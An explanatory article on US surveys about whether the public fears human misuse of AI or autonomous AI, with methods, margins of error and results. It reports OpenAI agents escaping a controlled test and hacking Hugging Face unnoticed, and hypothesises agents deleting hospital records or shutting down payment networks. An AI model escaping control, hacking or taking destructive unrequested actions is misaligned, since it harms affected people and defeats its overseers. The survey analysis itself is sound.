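# What surveys show about whether the public fears human misuse or autonomous AI

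## The two fears and how surveys ask about them

Pollsters have asked the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) for most of a decade, and two dangers come up repeatedly. One is that people will use AI to do harm, for instance in fraud, terrorism or surveillance. The other is that AI systems will do harm on their own or escape human control. Researchers can disagree about which worries people more, because the published results can be read as showing that the public fears human misuse most, that it fears autonomous AI about as widely, or that it worries more about ordinary harms such as job loss than about either. Most of the surveys sampled only adults or voters in the United States, so their results don't represent the public in general.

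Which fear is more common could matter for policy. People who mainly fear criminals may want checks on who can use powerful models, while people who mainly fear runaway systems may want limits on building them at all. Many measures, such as safety tests before release, would address both fears.

### Misuse, autonomous AI and the cases in between

Misuse means people using AI to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write thousands of convincing emails in a bank's name to collect passwords. Terrorists, companies and governments can also misuse AI, and the harm need not be illegal. A ministry that uses AI to pick its critics out of street-camera footage is misusing it in this sense, even if local law allows it.

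Autonomous AI systems act without a person directing each step, and the fear is that they will do harm on their own. Many are agents, programs that pursue a task through a long series of actions such as running code or sending messages. For example, an agent told to cut a company's storage costs might delete the patient records of a hospital that rents the storage, though nobody asked it to. The graver version of this fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe this risk as science fiction that has become a more pressing concern. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), one of the incidents that fed fears of catastrophe was the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company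 that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

Some cases fit neither description neatly. A thief might send an agent to rob one bank, and the agent might shut down a whole payment network to get in. The thief intended a crime, but the agent caused the larger harm. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty, since a government decides to deploy them but they select their own targets. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an early American survey that included an item on such weapons. The item described military robots that attack without human control and added that armies and terrorists could readily deploy them, so a respondent who called the issue very important might have had either the robots or the terrorists in mind. Accidents are also hard to classify. If a faulty AI system blacks out a power grid, no one has misused it, and it may not have had much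 autonomy either.

Misuse also overlaps with everyday harms such as job loss, weaker privacy, false information and declining human skills. A fake video that a political campaign commissions is misuse, but a pollster may well classify it as false information. How common fear of misuse appears in surveys therefore depends partly on how pollsters classify such cases.

### Four ways of asking

A forced-choice question requires respondents to pick one of two or more options. An invented example is "Which worries you more, people using AI to cause harm or AI systems causing harm on their own?" The answers give a ranking but don't show how strongly anyone feels.

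A separate rating question asks about one danger at a time, for example, "How worried are you, if at all, that AI systems will act outside human control: very, somewhat, not very or not at all?" The answers show how worried people are about that danger, but pollsters can't rank it against another unless they ask the same question about both. Published summaries usually combine the top two answers, so a large share of the people reported as "worried" may be only somewhat worried.

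Forced choices and separate ratings can give very different pictures of the same opinions. If everyone in a survey put their worry about misuse at 9 out of 10 and their worry about autonomous AI at 8, all of them would pick misuse in a forced choice, even though separate ratings would show that they were very worried about both. Real results are less extreme, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar pattern. When asked to choose, 52 percent of Americans picked harm by humans using AI and 33 percent picked harm by autonomous agents, but 73 percent said in a separate rating that they were concerned about future AI threatening human survival.

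Another method is to let people pick from a list: "Which of these worry you most about AI? Choose up to three: losing jobs, loss of privacy, criminals using AI, AI escaping human control, false information, none of these." The results depend a good deal on how the pollster divides the subject. If the list has four options for misuse (scams, cyberattacks, fake videos, weapons) and one for autonomous AI, a limit on the number of picks may split the misuse answers, so that each option scores lower than a single broad one would. If there is no limit, the four options give respondents more chances to pick misuse.

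An open-ended question, such as "What, if anything, worries you most about AI?", lets people answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. This shows what is already on people's minds, which the other formats cannot do because their questions name the danger. But people may not mention a fear that they would readily confirm if asked, and sorting the answers involves judgement. For example, "robots taking over" could be about jobs or about the end of human control.

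### Acquiescence and framing

Many AI polls ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. This form is prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness, haste or lack of a settled view. *AI questionnaire* (2025), from the Canadian pollster Angus Reid Institute, includes the statement "I worry that advanced AI could act against human values in my lifetime", and some of the people who agree with a statement like this would also have agreed with its opposite. The questionnaire also contains favourable statements, such as one calling AI a force for good in society. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements makes acquiescence visible, since a respondent who agrees with everything gives contradictory answers, but it does not remove it. A more thorough remedy is to write out both sides and ask which comes closer to the respondent's view. AIPI's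 *AI Toplines* (2026) includes such two-sided choices alongside bare statements.

Agree/disagree questions can still be informative despite acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Zhang and Dafoe found that 82 percent of Americans agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, a statement that is hard to object to. Yet in the same survey, more people disagreed than agreed that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate. Acquiescence raises the level of agreement but doesn't determine it, and the effect is probably strongest where people have thought least about the subject.

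Framing is the choice of which danger, example or argument a question presents. A question about "risks from AI, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons" leads respondents to think of misuse, while changing the examples to "systems that resist being switched off" leads them to think of autonomous AI. Making an example more severe does not reliably raise the score. Zhang and Dafoe asked about AI systems that might go against their users' values, using physical harm to people as an example, and about failures of critical systems that could kill 10 percent or more of all humans. Respondents rated the second item as less important. The researchers attribute this to people discounting disasters they consider unlikely, which means that an answer about importance (and presumably one about worry) reflects both how bad a danger is and how probable it seems. *What does the public think about AI*, a review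 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns more generally that results depend heavily on framing, sampling methods and timing.

### Who answers the questions

A probability panel is a pool of people whom a pollster has recruited by random selection from the population. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveys one called the American Trends Panel, whose members answered the AI questions in Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) in June 2026. AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, uses another, AmeriSpeak. NORC selects households at random, each with a known chance of selection, then recruits them by mail, by telephone and in person, according to its *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2022).

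Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll in Connecticut call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers instead of using a standing panel, so people cannot volunteer to take part. They try each unanswered number at least three more times, according to the poll's *Methodology*.

People join an opt-in panel by volunteering to take surveys. YouGov, a commercial pollster whose clients include *The Economist* and CBS News, uses this type of panel. So does the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that both campaigns and polls on AI policy, for much of its polling. Opt-in panels are fast and cheap, but their members have chosen to spend time answering questions on a screen, so they are not an ideal sample for measuring attitudes to technology.

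Pollsters correct for such differences by weighting, or counting some answers more and others less so that the sample resembles the population. Suppose women make up 60 percent of a sample but 51 percent of the country. Each woman's answer then counts 0.85 times (51 divided by 60) and each man's about 1.23 times (49 divided by 40). If 70 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men are worried about AI, weighting changes the overall figure from 62 percent to 60. Actual surveys weight by many traits at once. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels, weighted by age, income, education, party, home ownership and other traits. Its weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36, so one person's answer could count about 18 times as much as another's.

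Probability samples need weighting too, because many of the people a pollster selects never respond. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists age, gender, region, race, education and the 2024 presidential vote among the traits used for weighting. Weighting cannot correct a difference on a trait that is left out. If keen users of AI join online panels more readily than other people of the same age, education and party, their views will still be over-represented after weighting.

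### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample misses the true figure by some amount, purely by the luck of the draw. The margin of error says how large that miss is likely to be. For a single percentage the formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent: if a pollster drew very many samples, the range from p minus the margin to p plus the margin would contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100. For a result of 50 percent among 1,000 people, p × (1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root of that is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. That is the margin Napolitan News Service (2026) printed for a survey of 1,000 registered voters.

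Pollsters quote the margin for 50 percent because it is the largest. For a result of 12 percent among 2,000 people, the formula gives 1.4 points. Weighting usually makes estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted people count for more of the result. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect and multiply the simple margin by its square root. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68, which raises its margin from 2.7 points to roughly 3.5. Similarly, the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) has a stated margin of 2.9 points, while the simple formula gives 2.1.

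For an opt-in sample, calculating the margin of error also requires assuming that weighting has made the volunteers equivalent to a random draw. No margin of error accounts for the effect of a leading question, even if the poll measures how people respond to that wording to within three points.

### Sponsors and their questions

AIPI has a stake in what its polls find. Axios' *Exclusive poll* noted that it favours a cautious approach to deploying AI. Slingshot, its public relations firm, says in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* that the aim is to promote regulation against catastrophic risk, and that it offered the polls to journalists as exclusives. AIPI's fundraising appeal, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, credits the institute's polling with getting policymakers to take AI risk seriously, and earmarks about a quarter of a $3.87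 million base budget for polling, research and events.

A sponsor influences a poll by choosing what to ask, how to word it, and which results to promote. This doesn't imply that anyone tampers with the numbers. AIPI works with outside polling firms, and where it publishes the full wording, anyone can judge the questions. A trade association could hire the same firm, ask the same panel about AI's use in detecting cancer and shortening airport queues, and publish equally correct percentages that leave the opposite impression. Academic surveys have funders too. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, helped pay for Zhang and Dafoe's study, but the researchers registered their planned analysis in advance, which limits the scope for picking out convenient results afterwards.

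### From 2018 to the extinction polls

Zhang and Dafoe's survey, which YouGov ran in June 2018, covered both fears. YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and kept the 2,000 who best matched census data on gender, age, race and education. Each respondent saw five of thirteen "governance challenges", chosen at random. They estimated how likely each one was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and rated how important it was to manage it. Cyberattacks, surveillance and the spread of fake content represented misuse, while "value alignment", the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, represented autonomous AI.

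Respondents rated the misuse items near the top, along with data privacy. Value alignment fell in a group they rated about 7 percent less likely on average and marginally less important. The gap is small, and all thirteen challenges scored between "somewhat" and "very" important. The researchers also noted that the top-ranked issues had been heavily covered in the news at the time, so the order may reflect the headlines of 2018 as much as any settled view about whether human misuse or autonomous AI is the greater threat.

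Elsewhere in the questionnaire, respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less severe of fifteen global risks over the next decade. They were more pessimistic about the long run: 34 percent expected that machines able to do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical human would be harmful to humanity. This includes 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Zhang and Dafoe also tested messages about an AI arms race with China. A message about the risk of a catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk, lowered support for military investment in AI, but one about the threat to civilisation, quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, did not change policy views.

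Extinction was therefore one of the answers respondents could choose in 2018. In 2023, pollsters asked about it directly. That July, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the newly founded AIPI. Axios reported that three in four Democrats and Republicans alike said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In the same poll, 86 percent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The words "could" and "eventually" make these statements easy to agree with, since a person can think something is possible without worrying much about it. An accidental catastrophe might also begin with a careless human as easily as with a machine acting on its own.

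## The view that people fear human misuse most

The clearest evidence for this view is a forced-choice question in the Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026. Fifty-two percent of respondents chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Twelve percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

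The wording is fairly even-handed, since both options mention harm to humanity rather than pairing a minor misuse with a catastrophe. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that the headlines of 2018 had pushed misuse up their ranking. Quinnipiac's poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which if anything favoured the other answer, but misuse still came first.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. The result shows that many more Americans put misuse first, but a forced choice doesn't measure how worried they are.

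### Could the lead be chance?

The margin of error for a single percentage doesn't apply to the gap between two percentages from the same sample. Each person who switches from one answer to the other lowers one share and raises the other, so the gap moves twice. The right formula is

standard error of the gap = √( (p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²) / n )

where p1 and p2 are the two shares and n is again the number of respondents. The standard error is the typical size of a miss due to chance, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error.

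Quinnipiac's AI poll in March 2026 had 1,397 respondents (eMarketer, *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI*, 2026), and its national poll in May had 1,316 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). If the September sample was as small as the one in May, the 19-point difference between the two shares, which add up to 85%, has a standard error of √((0.85 − 0.19²) / 1,316), or about 2.5 points. The margin of error is therefore about 4.9 points.

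That estimate is still too optimistic because it doesn't account for the precision lost to weighting. The May poll's stated margin for a single percentage, which includes the design effect, was 3.4 points, while the simple formula gives 2.7. The stated margin is 1.26 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 1.6. Widening the margin on the gap by the same factor brings it to 6.1 points, so the lead would be between 13 and 25 points.

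The exact sample size makes little difference here, because with the same design effect, a 19-point lead would exceed its margin of error even among 150 people. Misuse would still have led by 52 to 45 if all 12 percent who gave no opinion had picked autonomous agents.

The percentages don't show how people classified mixed cases, such as a hostile government that releases a swarm of agents. "Used by humans" arguably fits that fear better, so some of the 52 percent may be worried about what agents would do after a person launched them. The misuse option also covers careless companies, armies and criminals, while the other covers only agents.

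### Hacking and other risks rated separately

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from 18 September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with the view that people fear human misuse most, since they could worry about both but worry more about misuse.

An October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos seems to support this view. It surveyed 2,545 adults from Ipsos' probability panel between 9 and 13 October, with a margin of error of 2 points, according to News Radio 920's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). Respondents rated each risk separately. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 percent for many jobs disappearing and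 33 percent for human extinction. Majorities in every age group and among supporters of both parties rated the hacking risk as high.

The 73 percent figure is not a clear measure of fear of misuse. Breaking into computers is a typical crime, but the item describes AI doing the hacking without specifying who, if anyone, gave the order. Three months earlier, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and respondents who remembered that may have been thinking of AI acting by itself. The extinction figure is not a clear measure of fear of autonomous AI either, because a terrorist with an engineered virus could cause extinction as well as a runaway system could. The comparison shows that more people see a high risk of hacking than of extinction, which would probably be true whoever they thought was responsible.

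### What people say unprompted

Open-ended answers partly avoid this difficulty, because respondents often make clear whom or what they blame. The largest collection is in Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025). Civiqs, an American polling firm with its own online panel, surveyed more than 10,000 people about AI between April and August 2025. Only 19 percent trusted AI to be safe, while 65 percent did not.

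Civiqs then asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It sorted the answers into 11 groups and placed anyone who raised several concerns under the one they expressed most strongly. The most common concern was false or mistaken output, at 21 percent, followed by malicious use by bad actors, at 14 percent. Another 8 percent were most concerned about AI becoming autonomous, which Civiqs also labelled the "Terminator scenario".

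The gap widens if misuse includes a separate group for deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud, which drew another 8 percent. That brings misuse to 22 percent, nearly three times the share for autonomous AI and one percentage point above false output. However, not everyone in the deepfake group was talking about misuse. One respondent disliked the prospect of no longer being able to tell what is real. Conversely, some people in the false-output group complained about how easily misinformation spreads, which could involve deliberate deception.

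Another 12 percent fell into a group called "lack of control and regulation". The published answers in this group are mostly about missing rules and companies that rush ahead for profit, although the name could suggest loss of control over AI. Even if the whole group counted as fear of autonomous AI, the total would be 20 percent, still slightly below the 22 percent for misuse. A lead that small would depend entirely on how Civiqs sorted borderline answers.

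The Civiqs answers support the ranking, though the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Most respondents were mainly worried about something other than misuse or autonomous AI. The answers also date from 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. Asking the same question again would show whether those incidents had made more people think of autonomous AI.

In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold 1,184 written conversations with members of its American panel. The interviewer first asked what they would want to tell the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. It then adapted its follow-up questions to each person's answers, up to 12 questions. YouGov grouped the answers into 13 themes and scored each for engagement and sentiment, where a low sentiment score means negative feeling.

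YouGov called "misuse and harm prevention" the most emotionally charged theme, but it had neither the lowest sentiment score nor the highest engagement score. It scored 3.1 out of 10 for sentiment and 7.5 for engagement, while long-term existential risk scored 2.5 for sentiment and AI's effect on relationships and human skills scored 7.7 for engagement. One in five interviewees raised existential risk, and they mentioned it 1,383 times, an average of nearly six times each. A minority seems to hold this fear strongly, which makes it hard to defend the claim that misuse stirs the most feeling.

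The themes also overlap. The existential risk theme included AI "being weaponized", which may be misuse, while the misuse theme included self-harm and the protection of vulnerable users. The respondent YouGov quoted under misuse wanted companies to keep children safe when they consult AI agents, a concern that doesn't involve criminals. YouGov also cautions that its interviewees do not represent the country, since they had opted in to chatting with an AI. People who are uneasy about autonomous systems might well have declined. The interviews show how people talk about misuse, but they can't establish how many Americans fear it most.

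For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering open-ended questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April 2026, then transcribed and categorised their answers. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Only the erosion of truth has much to do with misuse. One man from Ohio said that AI could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands", but that he was enjoying it for now. A few respondents said that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

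### Earlier polls on misuse

Pollsters asked about misuse for some years before they compared it with autonomous AI. For example, MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, surveyed 2,037 people in 2021 and 2,050 in 2022 for its *Harris AI Poll*. Americans were concerned about malicious use and lack of transparency in both years, though less so in 2022. MITRE also reported on social bias and on AI determining the actions of vehicles and of water, electricity and gas systems. The items on vehicles and utilities come close to autonomous AI, but they describe machines doing an assigned job, and none of the five items describes a system escaping control. The poll therefore shows that Americans were already concerned about misuse in 2021, but not whether they feared it more than autonomous AI.

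The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll concentrated on catastrophe and extinction, but by March 2024 the institute was asking about misuse in detail. Its *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* polled 1,114 people on AI models with both a beneficial use and a harmful one. Respondents could choose to let private companies develop the technology freely, to develop it slowly under regulation, or never to develop it.

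| Beneficial use | Harmful use | Never develop | Develop slowly, with regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research for longer, healthier lives | More powerful biological weapons and viruses | 33% | 60% |
| Protecting computers from attack | Launching cyberattacks | 34% | 58% |
| Elegant writing | Scam emails | 51% | 42% |
| Riveting films | Fake videos smearing public figures | 53% | 40% |
| Beautiful works of art | Child pornography | 63% | 32% |

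No more than 8 percent chose free development in any of the cases the institute described in full. The margin of error was 5.1 points, compared with 2.9 under the simple formula, so the weighted sample was only about as precise as a random sample of 370 people. The differences between the answers about scam emails and those about biological weapons are still too large to attribute to chance.

These questions described a specific misuse but gave no example of AI acting by itself, and the institute campaigns for caution, so they are poor evidence of which danger people fear more. The answers do show that when a question mentions a plausible abuse, many people would give up a technology with real benefits to prevent it.

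### Why misuse might come first

Several explanations seem plausible, but these polls offer only indirect evidence about them. Directly testing them would require a randomised survey experiment that changed one aspect of a danger and kept the rest the same.

People may fear misuse more because it is more familiar. Most people have received a scam message, and many have seen a deepfake, but few have watched an AI agent escape its owner's control. Some of Civiqs' respondents described misuse as already under way, and one mentioned faked politicians' voices and fake calls about voter registration. The AI Policy Institute found that more people would forbid a model that writes scam emails than one that could help create biological weapons. That is consistent with familiarity mattering, but the two models also offered different benefits, and people may have been more willing to give up elegant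 writing than a longer life.

Familiarity also doesn't easily explain the answers to Quinnipiac's question, which is about AI harming humanity. Nobody has experienced that, whether at a person's command or not, so respondents would have to extrapolate from fraud to something much larger. Researchers could test whether they do by randomly assigning people to read a news report about an AI-assisted scam, one about a runaway agent, or no report, and then asking all of them to choose between the two dangers.

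Misuse also gives people someone to blame. In Civiqs' survey, one respondent called the technology benign and said that "humans with bad intentions" were the problem. Another, whom Civiqs counted under job loss, was not scared of AI but of capitalists who want to replace workers with it. Slingshot Strategies got its most viscerally negative reactions when it asked about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sharing sexualised images of women and minors. One woman wanted the whole company jailed. The subject would have horrified people in any case, but she was angry at the people in charge rather than the software.

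Many Americans are suspicious of the people behind AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging AI's use, 78 percent said yes to "give themselves more power", though 71 percent also said yes to scientific and medical advances.

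This distrust doesn't clearly explain Quinnipiac's result, because it could increase fear of either human misuse or autonomous AI. A company that releases an agent it can't control is also to blame, and people who distrust its leaders have good reason to expect careless releases. An experiment could test whether blame makes the difference by describing the same blackout to everyone and varying only whether the cause was a criminal using AI, a company's negligence, or an agent acting without instructions. If the criminal version worried people most, that would support the idea that intent matters, but if the company version worried them just as much, having someone to blame might be enough to cause the added worry.

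People can fear misuse without believing that AI has aims. One Civiqs respondent described AI as "a machine designed to give answers that look right". Someone with that view can easily imagine a fraudster using the machine, but may find the idea of it turning on humanity absurd. This would explain why both people who think AI is powerful and people who think it is overrated can fear misuse.

The belief that AI is mere software would explain the lead for misuse only if respondents take "autonomous AI agents doing harm" to mean machines with intentions. People who hold that belief could still fear an agent that has no hostile aim but deletes a hospital's records to save storage. Researchers could test this by asking half of a sample to compare misuse with agents that pursue their own goals, and the other half to compare it with agents that cause serious harm by mistake. A smaller lead for misuse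 in the second group would suggest that some people choose misuse over autonomous AI because they doubt that machines have intentions.

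## The view that fear of autonomous AI is as widespread

People who fear misuse more may still be very afraid of AI itself. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, respondents who had to choose between the two picked misuse by 52 to 33 percent. Respondents also rated how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned, and 11 percent not concerned at all.

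Other pollsters found majorities that autumn too, using different questions, so the result doesn't depend on Quinnipiac's methods.

### Four more polls from autumn 2026

Public First, a London-based pollster, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. That share was 70 percent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent among Donald Trump's voters. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, and that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose "almost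 certain". The stated margin of error of 2.2 points matches the formula for a simple random sample, so it probably doesn't account for weighting.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 73 percent believed AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent the technology from causing serious harm to society. Fifty-five percent thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad.

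In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, so the high rating for human control does not just reflect people calling every goal important.

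The fourth poll, from CBS News, found that most Americans were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, although this was not the most common worry it reported.

### What these answers measure

The CBS question comes closest to measuring fear of autonomous AI because it describes AI models acting on their own. The other questions are more open to interpretation.

Quinnipiac's survival question, like the ABC News item on extinction, doesn't specify whether people or AI systems would be responsible. Even if all of the 33 percent who chose autonomous agents in the poll's forced choice were also among the 73 percent concerned about survival, that would leave 40 percent of the sample, more than half of those concerned, who did not put autonomous agents first. Some of them probably feared both dangers but feared misuse more. Others may have had misuse in mind when they answered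 the survival question, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

The Politico question has the same ambiguity, and the word "could" makes a risk easier to affirm, as it did in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll. Fewer respondents choose answers that describe the risk as high. In the Politico poll, 37 percent called the risk significant or destruction almost certain, close to the 33 percent who saw a high risk of extinction in the October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

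Roughly a third of Americans, or slightly fewer, seem to consider such a catastrophe probable, while a much larger group, 73 percent, is concerned about the possibility. People can reasonably be concerned about an unlikely disaster if it would be bad enough, so the 73 percent figure doesn't measure how many expect AI to turn on humanity.

AP-NORC instead measured what people want the government to do. Nearly everyone would presumably call preventing nuclear meltdowns very important, including people who think a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Respondents rated human control of AI as important as protecting workers, but we can't tell how they would rank it against stopping criminals, because none of the other priorities that Ortutay and Sanders list concerns misuse.

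"Human control" can also refer to ordinary decisions. In a March question about medical scans from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81 percent preferred to rely on both AI and a human, and only 3 percent on AI alone. Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac said that most people would want a human involved even if the AI tool were proven more accurate. People can want a doctor to check a scan without fearing that the software will escape human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, likewise describes people who use AI but object to giving it authority.

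The Reuters/Ipsos result is the weakest support for this view. It shows that most Americans think AI companies should do more to protect against "serious harm to society", but that phrase could mean mass unemployment, fraud or a runaway system. Respondents were also judging the companies' efforts rather than the danger itself.

### Ratings of oversight and misuse side by side

YouGov has come close to measuring both fears on the same scale. In March 2025, it asked 1,132 adult citizens how concerned they were about 15 possible results of AI and, in a separate question, about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2025). It repeated both questions with 1,099 people between 31 March and 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The table gives the percentages for human oversight, extinction and four dangers that mostly involve misuse.

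| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, 2025 | Very concerned, 2026 | Very or somewhat, 2025 | Very or somewhat, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 58 | 63 | 85 | 81 |
| Decline of human oversight in decision-making | 47 | 57 | 79 | 80 |
| More power for surveillance states | 46 | 52 | 76 | 75 |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 42 | 44 | 70 | 72 |
| Facilitation of criminal activities | 40 | 39 | 72 | 69 |
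| End of the human race | 14 | 18 | 37 | 45 |

In 2026, about as many people were concerned about declining human oversight as about deepfakes, and fewer were concerned about weapons or crime. Part of that gap comes from people who had no opinion. Eighteen percent were unsure how they felt about crime, compared with 10 percent for oversight. Among those who gave an opinion, 89 percent were concerned about oversight and 84 percent about crime.

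These ratings are good evidence that a mild form of the fear is as widespread as fear of misuse. But a decline of human oversight could mean that a bank lets software reject loan applications while managers remain free to take back the decision, which is some way short of loss of control. The end of the human race is a much more extreme outcome, and it worried far fewer people than any of the misuse items. A fairer comparison would be with an equally extreme form of misuse, such as terrorists using AI to wipe out humanity, but neither questionnaire included one. Whether fear of autonomous AI matches fear of misuse therefore depends largely on how severe a version of each danger the pollster describes.

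### Has the fear grown?

Between the two YouGov surveys, the share concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 to 45 percent, while the share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 49 to 38 percent. To judge whether a change between two separate samples could be chance, their margins are combined in the same way as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

margin of the change = √( margin₁² + margin₂² )

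YouGov reports margins of error, adjusted for weighting, of 4 points for 2025 and 3.8 for 2026, so the margin for the change between the two surveys is about 5.5 points. The eight-point rise is larger than that, so it probably reflects a real change among the kind of people who join YouGov's panel. The rise in the share who were very concerned, from 14 to 18 percent, is small enough to be chance.

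Strong concern about human oversight rose by ten points, while strong concern about crime and weapons hardly changed. Strong concern that AI would worsen mental health problems also rose by ten points, from 33 to 43 percent, so a more negative view of AI in general would explain the increases about as well as a growing fear of losing control. The format had also changed slightly, with each respondent in 2026 rating a random ten of the 15 items.

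Two readings a year apart can't establish a longer trend or show whether more people feared extinction in 2026 than in 2023. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll can't be used for that comparison, because the institute asked whether AI could eventually threaten the human race, not how concerned people were.

A survey series by Bentley University and Gallup covers all these years, but it measures whether people think AI does more harm than good. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought so was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026, according to Semafor, which says attitudes had been improving in the two years before that. If fear of extinction followed the same path, it would have dipped before it rose, and a comparison that started in 2025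 would exaggerate the long-term increase.

### The incident and the calls for a slowdown

The autumn polls followed a run of alarming news. Reuters reported that in the July hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a controlled test and neither company knew at first. Many warnings about autonomous AI describe a similar scenario.

In September, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", as quoted by Landymore. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10 percent. At about the same time, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, while President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China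 would gain an advantage.

Public First began its interviews for Politico within days of that essay. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a week later, 69 percent of respondents had followed news of the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight. Pollsters had not asked any of the autumn questions on survival, extinction or human control in the same words just before the summer, so the polls don't show whether these events made Americans more afraid of autonomous AI.

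In April, 45 percent of YouGov's respondents were concerned about extinction, and in September, 73 percent of Quinnipiac's were concerned about human survival. Any of three differences between the polls, rather than a rise in concern, could have produced part of this 28-point gap. YouGov asked whether AI *will* cause the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially* threaten human survival. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18 percent chose, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. YouGov also used an online opt-in panel, while Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone.

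The measurements that do span the events are about AI in general, and they show little or no change:

- **Harm in daily life.** In March, 55 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was 11 points higher than in April 2025. By the end of September the figure was 53 percent, so the increase came before the summer and did not continue through it.
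- **Effect on society.** Reuters and Ipsos found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36 percent in August and the highest level since they began asking in March. If the August poll had a similar margin of error, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the rise could be chance. August was also too late to serve as a baseline for the July incident, though it came before the September warnings.
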